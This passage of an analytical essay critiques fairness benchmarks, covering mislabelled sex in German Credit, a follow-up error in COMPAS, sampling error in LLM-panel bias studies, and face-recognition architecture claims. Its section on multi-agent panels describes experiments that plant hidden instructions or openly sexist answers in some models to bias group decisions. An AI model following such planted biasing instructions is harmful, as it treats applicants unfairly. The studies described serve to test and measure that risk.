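| 1 | Divorced or separated men | 50 | 20 | Male, divorced or separated |
| 2 | Women who are married, divorced or separated (106), and single men (204) | 310 | 109 | Female, divorced, separated or married |
| 3 | Married or widowed men | 548 | 146 | Male, single |
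| 4 | Single women | 92 | 25 | Male, married or widowed |
| 5 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | Female, single |

Under the 1994 labels, the German Credit data contains 310 women and 690 men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), which uses the data to study gender, gives the same numbers. But two thirds of the 310 people labeled as women are single men, and all 92 single women are labeled as men.

Under the usual coding, 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men have bad loans, so women look riskier by 7.5 percentage points. If the percentages in the Hamburg document are right, the true figures are 29.8% for women and 30.0% for men. Most of the apparent gap comes from single men, 36.8% of whom have bad loans.

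The usual coding distorts gaps in a model's behaviour in the same way. If a model approves 80% of men and 70% of women, whatever their marital status, the usual coding shows a gap of 2.1 points instead of 10. If a model instead approves 60% of single people and 80% of everyone else, regardless of sex, the usual coding shows a "gender gap" of 10.5 points. So a published gender gap on German Credit can be too small, too large or entirely due to marital status, and readers can't tell which from the paper. A debiasing method that closes the gap has equalised two groups that are both mostly men.

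Knowing about the error is not enough to repair it. The Hamburg percentages give only totals, and nothing marks which of the 310 people with code 2 are the 106 women. If a model approves 60 of the 92 single women and 180 of the 310 people with code 2, those 180 could include none of the 106 women or all of them. Based on this column alone, women's approval rate could then be anything from 30% to 84%. There is also no code listed for widowed women.

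Ulrike Grömping documented these errors in a 2019 report. The same repository, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, then published a corrected table, *South German Credit* (2019), whose description states that sex cannot be recovered. The old version stayed online and in use. Of the 22 publications on German Credit that Simson, Fabris and Kern checked, ten reported extracting sex or gender. Le Quy and colleagues split the column into sex and marital status in their survey. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) describes the dataset as a reliable benchmark that contains gender. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still builds its male and female groups from the 1994 labels, including "female, single", a category with nobody in it.

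The age column does not have this problem, so results by age on German Credit still mean what they appear to mean. Of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under, 42% have bad loans, compared with 27% of the rest. However, a test set of one fifth of the data would contain about 38 of these younger borrowers, so any rate measured for them would have a margin of error of roughly 16 points. That is too large to rank debiasing methods that differ by two or three points.

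### What COMPAS records

ProPublica's main COMPAS file also contains a mistake that researchers repeated for years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by assessment date and noticed too many at the end. ProPublica had arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so only people assessed by April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica applied this cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. The file therefore includes 998 people assessed after the cutoff, all of whom were arrested again.

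Removing them lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the measures of bias depends on which one you choose:

| | ProPublica's file | After Barenstein's correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Re-arrested among those with a medium or high score, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
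| Re-arrested among those with a medium or high score, white defendants | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because they are calculated only from people who were not re-arrested and the mistake added only people who were. ProPublica's best-known finding is therefore unaffected. Northpointe had defended its score using the share of high-scoring people who go on to be re-arrested, and the mistake made all of those figures too high. It can also distort new models trained on the file, because everyone assessed after April 1, 2014 was re-arrested, and a model given the assessment date can use it to predict the outcome.

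This mistake is easy to correct, but Bao and colleagues raised problems that are not. The most basic is that the data record arrests, not crimes. As an invented example, take two groups of 100 people, in each of which 40 people commit another crime. A model flags 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60 in each group, so it treats the groups identically. Suppose the police catch 20 of the 40 in the first group and 32 of the 40 in the second, regardless of whom the model flagged. Flagged people who commit another crime but are not caught are then counted as false alarms. The recorded false positive rate is 27 out of 80, or 34%, in the first group and 18 out of 68, or 26%, in the second. The recorded rates differ by about 7 points although the true rates are equal, and the model looks worse for the group whose crimes the police detect less often. Real policing is more complicated than this, and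 nobody has the record of undetected crimes needed to correct the rates.

The features have a similar problem, because past arrests are one of the main inputs and also depend on where the police patrol. The data also include little about the decision that the score was meant to inform. A judge may ignore the score when deciding whether to detain someone, and only people who are free can be arrested again, but the dataset does not clearly indicate who was detained before trial. If judges were stricter with one group, the people released from that group would be selected differently from those in other groups. The cutoff for a high score is also a local choice. Across American risk tools, the predicted chance of re-arrest for a "high-risk" person ranges from 10% to 42%.

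Researchers who ignore this context can apply a fairness measure backwards. Bao and colleagues report that some papers treat a high-risk prediction as the desirable result because re-arrest is the "positive" label in the file. Equal opportunity then means an equal chance of being correctly labelled dangerous, whereas Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases like loan applications, where a positive prediction is good for the applicant. Bao and colleagues conclude that nobody should use COMPAS as a generic benchmark for a new fairness algorithm, and that reviewers should ask for well-designed simulations instead.

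A common benchmark can still be worth keeping. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but reports results on COMPAS so that readers can compare its method with the earlier one it improves on, which was demonstrated on that dataset. It labels the experiment a technical comparison and warns that reliable ground truth does not exist. A shared dataset also reduces a weakness of simulations, that researchers can invent data to suit their own method.

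This defence works for a narrow claim, such as that one method leaves a smaller gap in recorded re-arrests than another on the same file. It does not support any claim about courts. It also requires that both methods ran on the same data. The shared dataset name does not guarantee this, because eight ways of handling race are in use and the file exists in corrected and uncorrected versions. Authors who want the comparison have to rerun the older method on their own version of the data instead of copying its numbers from the earlier paper.

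## Groups of language models deciding on income and credit

A language model can classify the rows of Adult or German Credit without any training on them if each row is written as a short text description. Developers also combine several such models into a panel, in which each model receives the others' answers before the panel reaches a joint decision. The claim that panels are more biased than single models is open to the same doubts about the underlying data as claims about other architectures.

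In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested groups of language models on the income and credit datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They concluded that discussion usually shrinks the gap between the sexes slightly but occasionally makes it much larger, and that testing each model alone cannot predict these increases.

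### How the panels worked

A typical Adult prompt describes a 57-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who works 55 hours a week in a professional job, and asks whether he earns more than $50,000, true or false. The German Credit prompts ask whether the customer's credit risk is high and include ten solved examples. Madigan and colleagues used 488 rows of Adult, 763 rows of German Credit, and ten models released in 2024 and 2025 by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

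They formed 12 panels for Adult and eight for German Credit. Three of the Adult panels had four or five members, and the rest had three. Discussions took one of two formats and lasted up to five rounds. In the "memory" format, the models take turns and each reads the discussion so far. In "collective refinement", every model first answers alone and then revises its answer after reading the others'. The three-member panels used both formats and the larger ones used only collective refinement, so there are 21 panel results for Adult and 16 for German Credit.

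For each model and each panel, Madigan and colleagues calculated gaps in accuracy, precision (the share of positive answers that are correct), F1 score, true and false positive rates, and equalized odds. Their appendix defines the equalized odds gap as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, but the published numbers are the larger of the two, as in Fairlearn. For example, GPT-4.1 on Adult has gaps of 0.131 and 0.049 and an equalized odds gap of 0.131, where the sum would be 0.180. All the gaps are unsigned, so if a model favours men by 0.07 and its panel favours women by 0.07, the reported gap is the same for both.

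### Small typical changes and a long tail

Madigan and colleagues compared each panel with each of its members by the proportional change in the gap:

$$\frac{\text{panel's gap} - \text{member's gap}}{\text{member's gap}}$$

The median relative change in the accuracy gap was −0.029 on Adult and −0.083 on German Credit. The ten single models had an average accuracy gap of 0.110 on Adult, so a typical panel would have had a gap of about 0.107. The 99th percentile, which only one comparison in a hundred exceeds, was +1.29 on Adult and +1.31 on German Credit, which means the gap more than doubled.

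Three of the Adult panels show how these numbers arise:

| Members | Accuracy gap of each member alone | Panel, memory | Panel, collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.052, 0.142, 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |

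The top panel had the largest increase on Adult, 133%, but its gap was still between those of its members. The increase is so large because it is measured against GPT-4o-mini alone, which had an unusually small gap. Compared with GPT-4.1-nano, the same panel reduced the gap. Of the 21 panel results on Adult, six had a smaller accuracy gap than every member, and only three had a larger one than every member, by at most 0.021.

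### Dividing by a small gap

A proportional change can't go below −1, because a gap can't shrink by more than its full size, but it has no upper limit. The proportional changes would therefore have a long upper tail even if discussion moved gaps up and down by equal amounts. On Adult, the plain differences in the accuracy gap before and after discussion ranged from −0.078 to +0.069, which is nearly symmetrical, while the proportional changes for the same two cases were −0.49 and +1.33.

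The tail also consists of very few cases. The 12 Adult panels yield 67 comparisons between a panel and a member, so the 99th percentile lies between the two largest changes. Both involve GPT-4o-mini, which has a gap of 0.052. The third largest change is only +0.46. For accuracy, recalculating from the published gaps gives a median of −0.028 and a 99th percentile of +1.28, almost exactly the reported values. The precision and F1 percentiles match less well, so Madigan and colleagues may have used a slightly different set of comparisons for those.

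The precision gap has the most dramatic figure, a 99th percentile of +9.2 on Adult, or roughly a factor of ten. It comes mainly from the panel of GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had a precision gap of 0.256 in the memory format. The change depends on which member one divides by:

| Member | Precision gap alone | Change to the panel's 0.256 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.023 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.153 | +0.7 |
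| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.277 | −0.1 |

Replacing Grok with this panel would produce a much larger precision gap, at least on these rows, while replacing Claude would produce a slightly smaller one. If Grok's gap had been 0.033 instead of 0.023, the change would have been +6.8 instead of +10.1, and a single row could easily shift a precision gap by 0.01. Madigan and colleagues then divided the 99th percentile by the median change, which for precision is only 0.062, so the 148.5× they reported comes from dividing by a small number twice.

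In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave chains and networks of models 70 scenarios, each with three people who differed in age, gender and race, and asked the models to split 100% of the probability among the three. They measured how unequal each split was with the Gini coefficient, which is zero for an equal split, and divided each later value by the first model's. In a fully connected network, this ratio reached 2.04 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.20 with DeepSeek-R1. The ratio doesn't show the size of the increase, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and a rise from 0.30 to 0.60 both give 2. The raw coefficients, listed in an appendix, are a better basis for comparing models. The prompts may also have produced some of the effect, since at least one told the first model to consider "age, race, gender, and other demographic characteristics".

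Proportional changes are useful only when the starting gap is well above its sampling error, and most gaps on the Adult dataset are not. Reporting both gaps and the difference between them avoids this problem.

### Eighteen women

Sampling error is the difference between the gap in a sample and the gap one would find with unlimited data from the same source. If the 488 Adult rows are a random sample, about 162 describe women and 326 describe men. Few women in Adult earn more than $50,000, so only about 18 of the 162 women would, compared with about 99 of the men. The true positive rate for women is therefore calculated from only about 18 rows.

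The standard error of a gap between two independent rates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w} + \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}$$

where $p$ is the rate and $n$ the number of people behind it. With a true positive rate of 0.6 for both sexes, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{18} + \frac{0.24}{99}} \approx 0.126$$

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the data on women. The standard error stays above 0.1 for any true positive rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or roughly 0.25 in either direction.

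The largest gap in true positive rates between women and men for any model or panel on Adult was 0.151, a little over one standard error. A model with identical true positive rates for both sexes would still show an average gap of about 0.10 in samples like this one, and the ten single models averaged 0.087. So these 488 rows don't establish whether any of the models treats high-earning women and men differently.

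The panels' median change on this measure was −0.80, which appears very good, but each of the 18 women accounts for 5.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 alone had a gap of 0.131, and its panel with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 0.000. Classifying two or three women differently would be enough to produce that change.

Accuracy gaps are more precise because they use every row. With accuracies of about 0.9 for women and 0.8 for men, the gap's standard error is about 0.03. The average gap of 0.110 is therefore real, but Adult's different base rates for men and women would produce most of it even if the error rates were equal. A change of 0.02 or 0.03 between a model and its panel is harder to interpret.

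Madigan and colleagues ran the panels and the single models on the same rows, an advantage that this formula ignores. If the sample happened to include 18 women whose incomes are easy to guess, every system benefited, and that shared luck largely cancels when one system's gap is subtracted from another's. Only the rows on which the two systems disagree add to the error. If the panel alone recognises $b$ women and the single model alone recognises $c$, the difference between the two systems' true positive rates among $n$ women is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

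Suppose a panel and a single model disagree on 3 of the 18 high-earning women and 10 of the 99 high-earning men. The standard error of the difference between their gaps is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{18^2} + \frac{10}{99^2}} \approx 0.10$$

With separate samples, the standard error would be about 0.18. Pairing nearly halves it in this example, but a change of 0.10 between two gaps would still be only one standard error.

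Readers can't do this calculation for the actual panels because it requires the number of rows on which each pair of systems disagrees. The published results give every gap to three decimal places, without intervals. The percentiles describe how much the panels differ on these rows, but they don't measure how much the results would change with other rows.

Methods for calculating intervals were available. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) derives an interval for the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions and uses the Adult dataset. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) gives intervals for differences between groups, including gaps in true and false positive rates, and these widen as the sample shrinks. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) combines two approaches so that intervals remain valid for very small groups. It also cites surveys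 which found that researchers who ignore sampling error report chance differences as bias and overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

Bootstrapping, the easiest method and one many analysts would use, can give a misleading interval for the gap. It draws new samples from the 488 rows with replacement, recalculates the gap each time and uses the spread as the interval. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* shows that, for several summaries of group disparities, resampling adds a second layer of noise, which pushes the estimates further upward and makes the intervals unreliable. For the difference between two systems, the analyst should at least resample whole rows, so that both systems' answers to the same person stay together.

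### What German Credit adds

At first sight, the German Credit results closely match the Adult results. The 99th percentile for the accuracy gap is +1.31 on German Credit and +1.29 on Adult, and the median change in the true positive rate gap is −0.80 on both datasets.

But the German Credit percentiles can't come from the German Credit results that Madigan and colleagues list panel by panel. The precision gaps there run from 0.069 to 0.126 for single models and from 0.085 to 0.122 for panels, so no panel's gap can be twice a member's. The reported 99th percentile is +4.14, which would make a panel's gap about five times a member's. For the true positive rate, the largest proportional fall in the list is −0.58, so the median can't be the reported −0.80.

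The reported figures do match Adult. Madigan and colleagues ran eight three-member panels on both datasets, and one can repeat the calculation for these eight with either set of results:

| Proportional change | Reported for German Credit | Recalculated from German Credit | Recalculated from Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap, median | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy gap, 99th percentile | +1.31 | +5.9 | +1.29 |
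| Precision gap, 99th percentile | +4.14 | +0.46 | +4.08 |
| True positive rate gap, median | −0.80 | −0.03 | −0.80 |

For eight of the 12 panels, the percentiles under the German Credit heading are almost certainly Adult percentiles. If so, the two datasets appear to agree closely because Adult results are being compared with themselves.

Discussion nearly eliminated the measured gap in true positive rates on Adult but left it almost unchanged in the recalculated German Credit results. In those results, the tail for precision mostly disappears. The tail for accuracy gets longer, but again because of a tiny starting value. GPT-4o-mini alone had an accuracy gap of 0.006, and its panel had a gap of 0.044 in the memory format. In plain differences, the changes in the accuracy gap on German Credit ranged from −0.073 to +0.045, so the largest falls were bigger than the largest rises.

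It is unclear whether this is an interaction between panel and dataset, because the Adult half of the comparison depends on 18 women. In the German Credit half, the dataset's usual sex labels are wrong for many borrowers. This problem is slightly different for language models than for ordinary classifiers, because the prompt contains the word "Female" or "Male", which may affect the model's output whether or not it is true of the borrower. A gap between the two labels therefore includes any effect of the word itself, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show a bank how the panel treats its female customers.

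The question in the German Credit prompt is also whether the credit risk is high, so the positive answer is probably the bad one for the applicant, as it is in COMPAS. In that case, the gap in true positive rates reflects how often the models identify bad borrowers, whereas on Adult it reflects how often they identify high earners. Agreement between the two results would then be hard to interpret, and even without this problem, agreement between two datasets is weak evidence for a general claim.

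Madigan and colleagues acknowledge that two financial datasets are a narrow basis for their findings. They explain that repeating the simulations is expensive, because each discussion requires many paid requests to the models, and that there are few good benchmarks for this kind of test. They ask other researchers to build and release larger benchmarks.

### Why the whole panel still needs testing

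They advise banks to test a panel as a whole and not rely on tests of its members. A simple vote is enough to justify this advice, even without the long tail. Suppose three models each judge nine women and nine men who would all repay, and each model approves six women and six men, so none of the models has a gap. If all three refuse the same three women, but each refuses a different three of the men, a majority vote gives loans to six women and all nine men. The panel then has a gap of 0.33.

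This gap comes from the overlap between the models' mistakes, which testing each model alone doesn't measure. The models in the example don't communicate, so a panel can have a gap that none of its members has, even without discussion. To show that discussion causes bias, researchers would have to compare a panel's final answers with a vote on its members' first answers. Madigan and colleagues report comparisons only between panels and single models.

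Discussion can plausibly add something of its own. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a model from physics in which each member leans slightly toward one option and also tends to follow the others. If $m$ is the panel's average position, from −1 (everyone chooses option A) to +1 (everyone chooses option B), then for a large panel

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left[\beta\,(J m_t + h)\right]$$

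where $J$ is the strength of conformity, $h$ is the initial lean, and $\beta$ is large when the answers contain little randomness. When $\beta J$ is above 1, even a tiny lean grows into near-unanimity. Take $\beta h = 0.05$ and a panel that starts with a 52.5% majority for B. With $\beta J = 1.5$, the majority grows to about 77% by the fifth round and eventually to 94%. With $\beta J = 0.5$, it never gets beyond about 55%. In small panels the change between the two regimes is gradual.

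Okawa tested the idea with ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that recommended stocks. At low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, the panel reached a consensus in favour of American companies within one or two rounds. This mostly didn't happen at higher temperatures, and mixing different models also weakened the effect. Madigan and colleagues used panels of different models, which is consistent with the small changes they typically found. But Okawa measured a preference for American stocks, not a gap between groups of people, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than the claim about fairness.

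In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models predict which pupils would fail a course, using school records of 395 pupils in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese. They deliberately introduced bias through hidden instructions that told some of the models to favour girls or boys in borderline cases. They then measured how far the predicted failure rates of the two sexes moved relative to the same system without the instruction. This measure is a simple difference, not a ratio, so a small starting gap can't inflate it.

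When five models each worked alone, instructions to favour girls moved the mathematics predictions by an average of 0.246, compared with 0.095 for instructions to favour boys. On the Portuguese records, instructions to favour boys had the larger effect in all five models. A team with only the mathematics data would have concluded that language models are easier to bias toward girls.

Wu and colleagues also report that biasing every model in a system has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of biasing each one separately. In their largest system, which combined three language models with a conventional classifier, this was clearly true of Gemini 3 on the mathematics data with instructions to favour girls (0.366 against a sum of 0.188). The joint effect was also larger for GPT-5.4 (0.103 against 0.070), but the difference was only about the size of one reported margin. For Claude Sonnet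 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The general claim therefore depends heavily on Gemini 3.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that bias planted in one member of a hiring panel spread to the others and persisted after the researchers removed it from the prompt.

### A better design, and rankings that still change

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) fixed several weaknesses in the earlier designs. They used Adult, COMPAS and Diabetes (American hospital records, used to predict whether a patient returns within 30 days). From each they drew 1,000 rows, with 250 for every combination of sex and outcome. The true positive rate for women is now calculated from 250 people instead of about 18, which cuts the standard error of the gap between women and men from 0.126 to about 0.044. The equal numbers also give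 women and men the same base rate, so a difference in base rates can no longer produce an accuracy gap. But the samples don't resemble any real group of applicants or patients, so the demographic parity gaps apply only to the samples.

They replaced the answers of selected panel members with openly sexist ones, such as that a candidate can't earn more than $50,000 because she is a woman, and counted how many later decisions changed. They ran every condition five times and compared runs without planted answers to see how often a panel's decisions change by chance. This happened often for some models, with up to 39% of decisions on Diabetes differing between two such runs. One run of a panel may therefore be a poor predictor of another, even on the same rows.

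The ranking of models by sensitivity to planted bias depended on the dataset. In a chain of five models, where each reads only the previous one's answer, planted bias on Adult changed between 19% and 27% of later decisions for Google's Gemma-4-12B and between 9% and 15% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was the more sensitive model on the other two datasets, with up to 41% of decisions in a chain changed on COMPAS and up to 44% on Diabetes. The main results average the three datasets, and this reversal appears only in the appendix, which reports each dataset separately.

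Other findings held on all three datasets. When one central model exchanged answers with four others, biasing the central model had far more effect than biasing one to three of the others. Dense networks, in which the models see several answers at once and then vote, were generally more stable than chains. Because these patterns recur with different people and outcomes, they are better supported than any ranking of models. But each panel consisted of five copies of the same model, so the results may not apply to mixed panels.

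Chataigner and colleagues also found that when they planted bias in the fourth model of a chain of Gemma-4-12B models, up to 20% of the final decisions flipped, while the gap in true positive rates between the sexes barely moved. Changes that affect both sexes equally, or that correct one mistake and introduce another, cancel out in the gap. They still matter to the people whose decisions flipped, and an auditor can detect them only with the panel's answers for each row, which a paired comparison of two gaps also requires.

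## Face recognition: does the network architecture cause the bias?

A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software counts two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close together. Most studies find that face recognition works better for men than for women. Researchers disagree about why, and some think certain architectures are inherently biased. If they are right, an architecture that works worse for women after training on one collection of faces should also do so after training on another.

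### Two explanations

The more common explanation is the training data. In 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry pictures turned a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. As Stinson (2025) recounts in *Fuck the Algorithm*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". LeCun wrote that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), some researchers make a similar assumption about face recognition and expect training data with equal numbers of women and men to remove most of the accuracy gap between them.

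Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, calls this view a "surprisingly sticky belief" and argues that design choices contribute to the harm. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises part of the argument, repairing the data requires knowing in advance which sensitive attributes matter and having reliable labels for them throughout the dataset, which people rarely have. Hooker also points to the length of training and to differential privacy as choices that affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. Differentially private training limits how far any one record can change the model and adds random noise, so the model tends to miss patterns that appear in only a few records.

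Stinson's own example involves no machine learning. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then took longer than planned to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Alphabetical order determined who had to wait, and the only way to fix this in the data would have been to change people's names.

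But the rule would not have done this harm if every group's surnames were spread evenly over the alphabet. LeCun's claim is about changing the data while keeping the design, and Hooker's is about the reverse, so both can be true of the same system. Measuring how much the data and the design each contribute takes experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

### Equal numbers of women and men

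In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained one architecture, the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50, from scratch 42 times. They trained it once for each combination of two collections of web photographs (VGGFace2 and MS1MV2), three loss functions (the formula that training minimises) and seven mixes of women and men. For testing, they set the software so that it would wrongly match one in 100,000 pairs of different people, then measured the share of pairs of the same person it recognised.

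The table gives the men's result minus the women's, in percentage points, for the white subjects of MORPH, whose photos were taken under controlled conditions. All ten runs use the standard softmax loss, and the five training sets from each collection are the same size.

| Women in the training set | Trained on VGGFace2 | Trained on MS1MV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +34.7 | +14.6 |
| 25% | +20.9 | +8.9 |
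| 50% | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| 75% | +4.8 | +3.7 |
| 100% | −23.6 | −13.7 |

The mix of men and women in the training data clearly matters, so LeCun is partly right. But training on equal numbers still leaves a gap of five or six points, and adding women doesn't always help women. With VGGFace2 and the same loss, replacing a quarter of the women in an all-female training set with men raised accuracy for Black women in MORPH by 14.4 points.

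Whether balancing helped depended on the loss function. Albiero and colleagues also compared the full VGGFace2 dataset, which has more men than women, with a version balanced by removing men. Among MORPH's Black subjects, balancing cut the gap from 21.3 points to 9.8 with the softmax loss, but with a newer loss the gap rose from 9.3 to 10.6. The loss function is a design choice, so design and data interacted even in this experiment, which used a single architecture.

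A training set with equal numbers of men and women can still differ by sex in other ways, such as age. Albiero and colleagues estimated ages with a classifier and found that the all-male training sets had fewer people aged 16 to 29 and more aged 50 to 69 than the all-female ones. They considered the difference too small to matter much.

The choice of test photographs made the largest difference. For one network, trained on all of MS1MV2 with the newer loss, the gap between men and women was 0.03 points on studio-quality photographs from the University of Notre Dame and 0.2 points on MORPH's Black subjects. On IJB-B, a collection of celebrity images of very uneven quality, the same network recognised 52.4% of the genuine pairs for men and 25.7% for women. The network gets almost everything right on the easy tests, which leaves almost no room for a gap, and a team with only those photographs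 would have reported that it had no gender bias.

### 355 training runs

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) compared network architectures in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, and they write in the 2023 revision that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". They trained 29 architectures on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, using equal numbers of women and men. They trained each architecture with 9 to 13 combinations of loss function, optimiser (the rule for updating the network during training) and learning rate, for 355 runs in total.

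Their main fairness measure is rank disparity. For each test photograph, the researchers count how many photographs of other people the network places closer than the nearest photograph of the same person. This count is the photograph's rank, and a rank of zero means that the network got it right. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks of women and men:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{x \in \text{men}} \text{Rank}(x) - \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{x \in \text{women}} \text{Rank}(x)\right|$$

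Suppose the network fails on 4 of 100 photographs of women and 4 of 100 photographs of men, so the error rate is 4% for both. If each failure has a rank of 50 for women and 10 for men, and every other photograph has a rank of 0, the average ranks are 2.0 and 0.4, a rank disparity of 1.6. A few very bad failures can therefore determine the disparity. Ranks can also grow with the number of photographs in the collection, so a value on CelebA isn't comparable with one on VGGFace2.

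Dooley and colleagues then looked for the models with the best trade-offs, meaning those that no other model beat on both error and rank disparity. On CelebA, these came from five families of architectures: DPN, ReXNet, TNT, VoVNet and ResNet. On VGGFace2, they came only from DPN and ReXNet. This overlap is some evidence that architecture matters in a consistent way. DPN also had the lowest error on both datasets.

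The relationship between accuracy and bias also differed between datasets. On VGGFace2, the models with the lowest error also had low rank disparity. Someone with only that dataset could reasonably advise choosing the most accurate model without checking further for bias, but that advice would have failed on CelebA.

Chance may account for part of the difference between the lists. The 355 runs cover different combinations of settings, and the researchers repeated only the best ones with three random seeds. Some models, including VoVNet, varied a great deal from seed to seed. In the census experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, the order of the training records alone changed a gap, so an unstable model's place on a list based on single runs doesn't mean much.

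Dooley and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that untrained face networks, with random weights, show the same bias as trained ones, and to the same extent. They take this as a sign that the bias is built into the architectures, but it could also come from the test photographs. If the photographs of women are harder to tell apart, for instance because they vary more in hair and make-up, then any method of comparing images will do worse on them, trained or not. A gap that every architecture shares is therefore better evidence about the photographs than about the architectures.

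### Searching for a fairer network

In the second half of the study, Dooley and colleagues searched for new architectures. They started from DPN and used a search program, SMAC, to choose each of the three operations in DPN's basic building block from nine options, which gives 729 possible networks. The program also chose the loss function, optimiser and learning rate, aiming for both low error and low rank disparity. One search on each dataset produced three candidates for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. The candidates are named after SMAC, with digits that stand for the three operations.

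The next table compares them with standard models, before and after a debiasing method called "Flipped". This method randomly changes some training labels of the group that the model recognises better.

| Trained on | Model | Error (%) | Rank disparity | Error with Flipped (%) | Rank disparity with Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | 3.66 | 0.23 | 4.95 | 0.18 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56 | 0.27 | 5.87 | 0.32 |
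| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09 | 0.27 | 5.73 | 0.45 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin | 5.47 | 0.38 | 5.75 | 0.44 |
| CelebA | SMAC_000 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 5.20 | 0.03 |
| CelebA | SMAC_010 | 4.14 | 2.27 | 12.27 | 5.46 |
| CelebA | SMAC_680 | 3.22 | 1.96 | 12.42 | 4.50 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30 | 4.60 | 13.56 | 2.70 |

Dooley and colleagues describe SMAC_301 as the best model on VGGFace2 in both error and fairness, but by these numbers plain DPN has the lower error. DPN's 3.56% may be a mistake, since the appendix gives its error as 3.98% alongside each of the four other fairness measures. The ArcFace baseline's error on CelebA is also uncertain. It is 11.30% in the table but 4.35% in the text, and the lower figure would make the improvement much smaller.

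The appendix reports an accuracy gap of 0.03 for SMAC_301 and an error ratio of 0.58, defined as one minus the ratio of men's error to women's. With an average error of 3.66%, this implies error rates of about 5.2% for women and 2.2% for men. The same calculation for ReXNet gives 5.8% and 2.3%. The search reduced women's error by roughly half a percentage point but left it more than twice as high as men's.

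The most impressive figure in the table, the 0.03 for SMAC_000 with Flipped that Dooley and colleagues present as a 98.9% improvement, is hard to trust. Flipped more than doubled the rank disparity of the other two searched networks and roughly tripled or quadrupled their error, even though one of them, SMAC_010, differs from SMAC_000 only in one of the three operations and in its training settings. When a method's effect varies this much between such similar networks, a value close to zero may well be an accident of one run or one test set.

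The paper suggests a possible mechanism for SMAC_301's results. A small classifier correctly predicted a person's sex from the network's last layer 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for versions of DPN. That fits the idea that SMAC_301 relies less on sex, although it still makes more mistakes with women.

A more serious limit is that, in the published results, each new architecture was trained only on the dataset where the search found it, SMAC_301 on VGGFace2 and the other three on CelebA. If fairness belongs to an architecture, SMAC_301 should keep its advantage when trained from scratch on CelebA. This retraining check would have directly tested whether the fairness is "inherent".

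### Six test sets from three collections

Dooley and colleagues instead tested the finished networks on photographs from other datasets. They measured accuracy on six of these (LFW, CFP_FF, CFP_FP, AgeDB, CALFW and CPLFW), and the networks found by the search were the most accurate on all six. On LFW, SMAC_301 reached 96.6%, while two versions of DPN reached 93.0% and 78.7%.

Those two versions share an architecture but use different optimisers, SGD and AdamW. Changing this training setting therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about four times the difference between SMAC_301 and the better DPN. It is difficult to say how much of a result like this is due to the architecture.

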